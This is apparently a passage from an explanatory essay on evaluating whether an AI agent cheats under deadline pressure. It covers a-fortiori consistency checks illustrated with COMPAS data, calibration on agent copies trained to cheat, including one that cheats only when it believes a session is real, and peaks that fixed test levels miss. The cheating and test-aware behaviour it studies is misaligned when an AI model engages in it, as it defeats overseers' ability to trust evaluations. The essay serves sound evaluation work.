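A company that varies difficulty, deadline and tools together cannot put all its tests on one curve. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) offers a tool for this, based on a model of legal precedent. Each case has a value on several scales, and a past decision forces the same outcome in any new case that is at least as strong on every scale. For example, if a court classified a 30-year-old with five previous offences as likely to reoffend, it must do the same for a 24-year-old with ten, assuming that youth and previous offences both increase the risk. A case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome. The *consistency percentage* is the share of cases without such a conflict.

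The paper applied this to data on defendants assessed by COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The outcome was whether each person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the 5,873 cases were consistent. A few unusual cases accounted for most of the conflicts. A 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences did not reoffend, and his case conflicted with 1,765 cases of people who did. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences did reoffend, and her case conflicted with 2,296 others.

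This result is unsurprising because people's behaviour does not follow precedent. Consistency rose to 100% when van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with the outputs of a fixed risk rule.

An AI agent's behaviour is more like the defendants' than the rule's. Suppose the company treated each of its 1,000 sessions as a case. One instance of cheating at level 1 would conflict with every honest session, and one honest session at level 5 would conflict with every instance of cheating. The consistency percentage would then be zero, even if the agent's cheating rate rose at every level.

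The company should therefore treat each test condition as a case and use its 5% tolerance as the cut-off. Only level 3 is above the cut-off. If the response never fell, levels 4 and 5 would also be above it, so levels 3, 4 and 5 are all in conflict. That leaves two of the five levels, for a consistency percentage of 40%. This method has an advantage over a curve when there are several scales, because it ignores pairs of conditions that have no order between them. For example, the company would not have to decide whether a hard repair due in a month is a stronger test than a simple one due in an hour.

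A check that uses several scales would have to assume that each scale always pushes the response in the same direction, whatever the values on the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together are a reason to go. They found a similar problem in data about an invented welfare benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital. Living far away counted against the visitor if the spouse was an inpatient, but in the visitor's favour if the spouse was an outpatient. On the full data, consistency was 48.5% with one method of choosing each scale's direction. It rose to 100% after the researchers removed the scales without a fixed direction and relabelled the cases to match.

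Low consistency can also come from missing information. A later study, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025), analysed COMPAS's risk scores rather than the defendants' behaviour. Van Woerkom proved that decisions from a large class of statistical formulas, including the kind that COMPAS's developers said they used, must be 100% consistent, but the raw scores were 0% consistent. He thinks the most likely explanation is that COMPAS used information missing from the data, such as drug problems, although a more complicated formula is also possible. In tests of an agent, the missing information might be that a tool had stopped working in some sessions.

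Another result revealed a problem with the scales. COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each person, based mainly on the risk scores. These recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores but 100% consistent with the same scores converted to a scale of 1 to 10. Van Woerkom had proved that grouping scores can't increase consistency, so the conversion had to be faulty. He found that COMPAS had used different conversion tables for different people, at least three of them for general reoffending. Two teams of testers who each grade pressure from 1 to 5 could easily make a similar mistake and give the same grade to different levels of pressure.

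### Calibrating on models with a known fault

None of these statistics shows whether the company's replays would reveal cheating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare the problem to personality testing, where a questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if high scorers also behave like extraverts outside the test. Unlike psychologists, developers can train the behaviour into a model and then see whether the test finds it.

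The company could train one copy of its agent to cheat more at each tighter deadline, another to cheat mostly with about a week left, and a third never to cheat. Evaluators who do not know which copy is which would then run the five-level experiment on all three. If they report a steady rise for the copy that cheats mostly with about a week left, a steady rise for the real agent is poor evidence that its cheating has no peak.

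Kaur's analysis includes a formula for how much such a calibration should affect the company's confidence. Let q₁ be the chance that the experiment reports a reversal when there is one, and q₀ the chance that it reports one when there isn't. If the experiment finds no reversal in the real agent, the odds that the agent has one are multiplied by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose calibration gives q₁ = 60% and q₀ = 5%. The factor is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so an agent that started with a 50% chance of having a hill-shaped response still has about a 30% chance. If q₁ were 90% instead, that would fall to about 10%. But a high q₁ doesn't help if q₀ is equally high, because the experiment is then just as likely to indicate a reversal when none exists.

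The company should also train a copy to cheat only when it believes a session is real. This would test the replays as well as the statistics. If the evaluators find no cheating in that copy, a clean result for the real agent is only weak evidence that it won't cheat during live outages.

Calibration is limited because deliberate training may produce a cruder fault than the real one. A copy that learned to cheat whenever a prompt mentions a week could be easy to catch, while an agent that picked up the habit from ordinary training might cheat only in certain kinds of repair. The copy's written reasoning could also reveal what it learned. Missing the crude fault is therefore a serious warning about the experiment, but an experiment that catches it may still miss a subtler one.

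### Peaks the experiment can miss

The deadline is a week away at level 3 and a day away at level 4, so no session has three days left. An agent that cheats in 30% of sessions with three days left, but rarely at other deadlines, would pass. Adding a three-day level would catch this peak but could miss one at 36 hours.

The company could instead give each session a random deadline between an hour and a month. If a peak covers 2% of that range, about 20 of 1,000 evenly spread sessions will fall within it. If the system cheats in 30% of those sessions, the company should see about six cases close together, which is enough to justify a closer look, but at a rate of 5% it should expect only one, which is too few to stand out.

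Randomly assigning deadlines also doesn't extend the range tested. If the agent cheats more each time the deadline is shortened, down to an hour, the results still don't determine what it will do with ten minutes left, unless the company has good reason to think the same mechanism continues to operate. If the company's engineers start using the agent for ten-minute repairs, it will need to test a ten-minute deadline too.
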